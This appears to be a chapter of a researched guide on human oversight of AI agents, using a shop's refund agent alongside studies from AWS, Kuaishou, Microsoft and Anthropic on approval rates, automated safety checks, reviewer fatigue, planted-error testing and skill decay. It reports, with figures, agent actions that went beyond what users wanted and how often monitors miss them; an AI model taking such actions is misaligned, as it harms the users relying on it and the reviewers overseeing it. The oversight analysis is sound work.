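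The alert names the supervisor on duty, who has permission to issue refunds and reinstate orders. If she hasn't responded within 30 minutes, it goes to her deputy. The system must also act on her decision. Jarmak warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that some reviews record a rejection without blocking the action. The shop can test this by rejecting a refund in a test copy of its payment system and checking that no money moves.

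The supervisor finds that the refund did go through. She also notices that the two orders have different addresses. The customer had moved and reordered because the first order had her old address, so the agent cancelled the wrong one. The supervisor reinstates the second order and cancels the first before it ships.

She then records the run as a failure, with the cause, the version of the procedure and her name as verifier. If she wrote only "payment timeout, resolved", the shop would look for a fault at the payment provider and the procedure would keep its clean record. The agent can now add a step that compares the addresses, and the edited procedure starts a new trial.

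### What three companies found

Employees of Amazon Web Services, Kuaishou and Microsoft have published accounts of systems in which engineers and agents share this kind of work.

*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) followed eight engineers at Amazon Web Services who took turns dealing with faults in a data reporting service. The team kept a runbook, a manual of steps for diagnosing and fixing known problems. When a ticket arrived, an agent searched the runbook and the system's logs and posted a suggested diagnosis in a median of 36 seconds. An engineer then resolved the ticket. In the study's second phase, the agent also compared the engineer's solution with the runbook after each ticket closed, and suggested edits for the engineers to accept or reject.

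The study covered 232 tickets over 17 weeks. The averages below come from adding up its weekly figures.

| | Weeks 1–8: agent suggests a diagnosis | Weeks 9–17: agent also suggests edits |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Average days to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Average days to resolve a customer's ticket | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| Runbook edits made | 28 | 21 |
| Edits per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |

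The averages don't support D'Antonio and Xie's conclusion that the team resolved incidents faster. Times fell during the later weeks of the first phase but rose again in the second. Edits also became rarer once the agent started suggesting them. The number of tickets had doubled, which left less time for editing, and the runbook may already have covered more of the problems. The study didn't cover a period before the agent arrived or include a comparison team, so it can't separate these explanations.

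D'Antonio and Xie's account is useful mainly as a description of what the engineers contributed. In one incident, a faulty internal library caused a problem that the runbook didn't cover. The agent retrieved a loosely related page, and an engineer solved the problem by intuition, then wrote a new runbook page. In another case, the agent suggested adding a check of a log file that didn't exist, and a reviewer caught the mistake. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting an agent read its own past feedback, because one wrong suggestion can lead to more, and say that its suggestions can't replace a policy that requires or rewards updates. The shop should make recording the cause part of closing a case, since a busy supervisor will otherwise skip it.

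Engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, can correct procedures more directly. *Bian Que* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in the company's shopping search engine. Each procedure lists the data to fetch and the steps for interpreting it. When a diagnosis is wrong, an engineer explains the mistake in a chat message. The system then changes the list if data was missing, or the steps if it misinterpreted the right data.

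Liu and colleagues tested the system on 104 past events for which senior engineers had written down the correct diagnosis. The system's first procedure gave the right diagnosis for 82 events. Within five attempts, at least one procedure was right for 98. The engineers then made corrections for the other six. Three of the six were right after one round of corrections, and five of the six were right after three rounds. The last was still wrong after five.

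These corrections show that engineers could supply knowledge the system lacked. But the researchers tested each corrected procedure on the event that had prompted the correction, so the results don't show whether it would handle the next event. The figure of 98 also depends on having the engineers' answers to identify which of five attempts is right, so the first-attempt result is a better guide to daily use.

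A 13-day test on live alerts at Kuaishou suggests that feedback helps the system diagnose later cases. Without feedback, the accuracy of its diagnoses fell from about 75% to 32%, while with feedback it stayed above 80% except for about two days around day seven. Kuaishou releases dozens of software updates a day, so its procedures go out of date much faster than a refund procedure would. Feedback also updated the system's memory of past cases, so the test can't show how much of the benefit came from correcting the procedures.

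Over six months of normal use, alerts fell by 75% compared with the month before the system was introduced, and the share needing no action fell from 80% to 15%. For every 100 alerts in the earlier month, 20 of which needed action, there were now 25, of which about 21 needed action. The engineers therefore had roughly as many real problems to deal with as before, but far fewer false alarms. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the company may have contributed.

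Malik's design for Azure has five levels of authority:

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Advisory | Suggest a repair that an engineer carries out |
| Supervised | Carry out a repair after an engineer approves it |
| Monitored | Carry out a repair that an engineer reviews afterwards |
| Autonomous | Handle approved types of incident alone |
| Self-improving | Also change its own procedures |

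To move up, an agent must meet limits on five measures for a minimum period: its success rate, the time it takes, how often it acts wrongly or needlessly, how often the system has to undo its work, and how often engineers override it. If the agent fails too often on one type of incident, it automatically loses authority for that type. A rise in failures across all types can return the whole system to the advisory level.

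The monitored level would suit the shop as a step between approving every refund and checking a sample. But the override rate becomes less useful as the agent gains authority, because engineers can't override repairs they don't review.

Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of well-understood incidents alone, in minutes instead of hours, and act unnecessarily in less than 5% of cases. The paper omits the number of incidents and the values of the promotion limits, so another organisation can copy the structure but would have to set its own limits.

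### How carefully people approve

All these arrangements depend on reviewers looking closely at what they approve. The most detailed usage data come from Anthropic, whose Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, unless the user has turned the prompts off. The company's earlier figures showed that users accepted 93% of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the share at 97%.

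A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely, but a plan also offers more to disagree with than a single command does.

Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers to use the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

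Fatigue may not explain that whole drop, because testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. The testers also had nothing at stake, whereas the shop's supervisor knows the products and will hear from the customers, so she would probably catch more than 13.6% of errors. But the 90% catch rate used for her so far is an assumption, like the reviewer accuracy in *READY or Not*. If she caught only 13.6%, 100 approvals in a row would exclude only failure rates above about 22%, and reviewing would pay for itself only if the procedure failed about one time in five.

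The same experiment compared the testers with auto mode, the automated check, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers had rejected only 6 of those. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. This is a good reason not to ask people for a quick second look at everything.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, which supports its decision to make auto mode the default. It also doesn't report how often auto mode stopped safe commands in these sessions, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100%. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the automated check stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still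 recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

As users gain experience, they more often let every action through automatically, but they also interrupt the agent more often. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on another Anthropic study, new users let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, an unofficial summary of the same study, gives a figure above 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. According to the summary, the interruption rate rises from 5% to about 9%.

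Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but these figures don't show whether users interrupt the right runs. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session.

### Better procedure or tired reviewer?

Suppose the supervisor corrects 4.5% of refunds in March and 1.5% in June. *The Digital Apprentice* treats a fall like this as a reason for promotion. But the rate could have fallen because there were fewer errors or because she caught a smaller share of them.

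| | Failure rate | Errors she catches | Refunds she corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| June, if the procedure has improved | 1.7% | 90% | 1.5% |
| June, if she has stopped looking closely | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

Ten planted errors would be enough to tell these two Junes apart. A supervisor who catches 90% of errors will find at least seven of the ten about 99% of the time, while one who catches 30% will do so about 1% of the time. Detecting a smaller decline takes more planted errors. The shop would need around 40 to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 70% with about a 5% risk of mistaking either rate for the other.

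Naturally occurring errors are too rare for measuring how often reviewers catch them. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items have defects. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would lower the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

The shop can plant errors safely by copying Anthropic's design, which changed only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command did nothing. Ten planted refunds a month would add $40 in review time, plus the work of writing them. The planted refunds should include subtle cases, such as two orders that differ only in the address.

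The shop should also count the good refunds she stops, since she could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining the two rates in a standard measure of how well someone tells good cases from bad:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of good cases stopped)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. If the supervisor catches 90% of errors and stops 5% of good refunds, her d′ is 2.93. If she later catches only 70% of errors but stops just 1% of good refunds, her d′ is 2.85, almost the same. She can still tell good refunds from bad ones but has become more lenient, so the shop should talk to her about when to stop a refund. If she catches 70% and still stops 5%, her d′ falls to 2.17, and she may need rest or training.

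Sampled checks provide evidence about real errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant. In June, a colleague could recheck 60 refunds the supervisor had approved, without seeing her notes, at a cost of $240. A colleague who catches every error would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one if the supervisor has stopped looking closely, and about a 10% chance if the procedure has improved. A colleague with the same training may overlook the same errors, so the shop should also wait for complaints and returned parcels before it treats the June refunds as correct.

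If the tests show that she now catches only 30% of errors, the shop should neither promote the procedure nor carry on as before. At a 5% failure rate, each $4 review would save only $2.25 on average, and most of the wrong refunds would still go out.

To prevent some of this, the shop should limit how many procedures can be on trial at once. Reviewing 400 refunds a month at ten minutes each takes the supervisor about three hours and twenty minutes every working day. A second procedure of the same size would nearly fill her day, and a third would force her to hurry. The shop can also watch how long her approvals take, since someone who approves a refund in 20 seconds can't have compared the orders, addresses and payments.

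Anthropic's experiment suggests that long runs of approvals are a problem, but it didn't test whether breaks or daily limits help. The shop could find out by planting errors early and late in the day and comparing how many the supervisor catches.

### How reviewers lose practice

Promotion relieves the supervisor of most of this work but also gives her less practice at it. Before promotion, about eight of the 400 refunds she reviewed each month were wrong. If she now checks one in twenty, she will see a wrong one about every two and a half months. The runs that the agent hands over will mostly be unusual, and she will have less experience of ordinary refunds to compare them with. If the procedure is suddenly demoted, she will have to review all 400 again.

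In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the everyday work that keeps operators able to deal with abnormal conditions, then relies on them when those conditions arise. Gan and Gan collect later evidence from medicine and aviation. After hospitals introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) during colonoscopies, doctors working without the AI found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the fall.

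Among 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice predicted how well they landed by hand better than total flying experience did. Other simulator research found that pilots who relied on automation retained their skill at controlling the aircraft better than they retained the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Likewise, the supervisor at the shop would probably remember how to issue a refund longer than she would remember which odd details suggest that a customer wanted both orders.

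Poor performance can also come from relying too much on the machine, which practice alone may not fix. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that even experts miss problems that an automated aid fails to flag, and that training and instructions had not prevented this. The shop can tell which problem it has by testing the supervisor with and without the agent's recommendation. If she catches errors alone but approves them when the agent recommends them, she is deferring to it. If she misses them both times, she has probably lost the skill or never had it.

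Gan and Gan modelled mathematically how much practice an organisation would choose to keep when its people work alongside an automated checker that sometimes fails. The model assumes that skill fades without practice, practice costs money, and new training takes time to help. The organisation pays for every missed error and chooses the amount of practice that minimises its total expected cost. The table shows the share of errors caught when the checker fails after working without interruption for a long time.

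| Automated checker | While it works | When it fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, human skill adds so little on an ordinary day that the organisation stops routine practice altogether. It then catches barely a fifth of errors when the checker fails. Stopping practice is still defensible in the model. Over a long period that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the worst. During failures, however, the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the one with the worst.

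These figures come from a simulation with invented settings, and its periods don't correspond to weeks or months. The result also depends on the automated checker partly substituting for human skill. If a better checker gave experts more to work with, it could instead make their skill more valuable. Gan and Gan propose testing the prediction by introducing a checking tool to different teams in random order and measuring how well each team detects errors without the tool.

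### What practice costs

Organisations can require a minimum amount of practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before they return. They also take an operating test every year. Airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days.

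Gan and Gan point out that these rules count practice and test it at fixed intervals, without linking the amount to a target for catching errors. The pilot study also shows only that practice and performance are correlated, which doesn't establish that a particular minimum works. Still, a rule is better than encouragement alone. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged American airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency wasn't well placed to determine how often pilots were doing so.

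To keep reviewers in practice, a shop could have each one handle ten refunds a month without the agent and judge ten difficult test cases. If a refund takes 15 minutes by hand, this costs about $1,200 a year per person. No longer reviewing every refund saves the shop about $6,200 a year when the procedure fails 2% of the time. Practice for five people would use up nearly all of that saving, so it makes more sense to train two people well and have their practice cover several procedures.

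The difficult test cases matter because ordinary practice contains few errors. At a 2% failure rate, a reviewer who checked ten real refunds a month would see a wrong one about every five months. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical training in which simulation with deliberate practice taught particular skills better than traditional clinical training did. The shop would still need to refresh its cases, because reviewers may learn to recognise the old ones.

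A proper test of skill costs more. Gan and Gan calculate that even 100 cases with errors and 100 without leave a standard error of about 0.25 in d′, which is low enough to detect the fall from 2.93 to 2.17 but not a small decline. At ten minutes a case, the test would take each reviewer 33 hours and cost $800, so the shop would probably use a shorter test and accept a less precise result.

Training people after a failure costs less, but it doesn't protect customers who need help before the training takes effect. Suppose reviewers lose 10% of their skill each month, measured in Gan and Gan's units, and new training starts to help only in the fourth month after a failure. To keep the minimum skill they need until then, reviewers must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times that minimum. In Gan and Gan's simulation, always keeping enough skill to catch half of all errors during a failure adds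 about 15% to an organisation's total cost with the best of the three checkers. It adds nothing with the other two, because organisations using them already practise enough.

A shop can often reduce the need for skilled reviewers by slowing down. If the refund procedure fails, the shop can tell customers that refunds will take three days, or have the supervisor stop more of the doubtful refunds. In Gan and Gan's simulation, when the best checker fails, letting reviewers stop 20% of good cases instead of 5% raises the share of errors caught from 21.5% to 50.6%. At the shop, that would mean holding up about 80 good refunds a month instead of 20, which is reasonable for a few weeks if the customers can wait.
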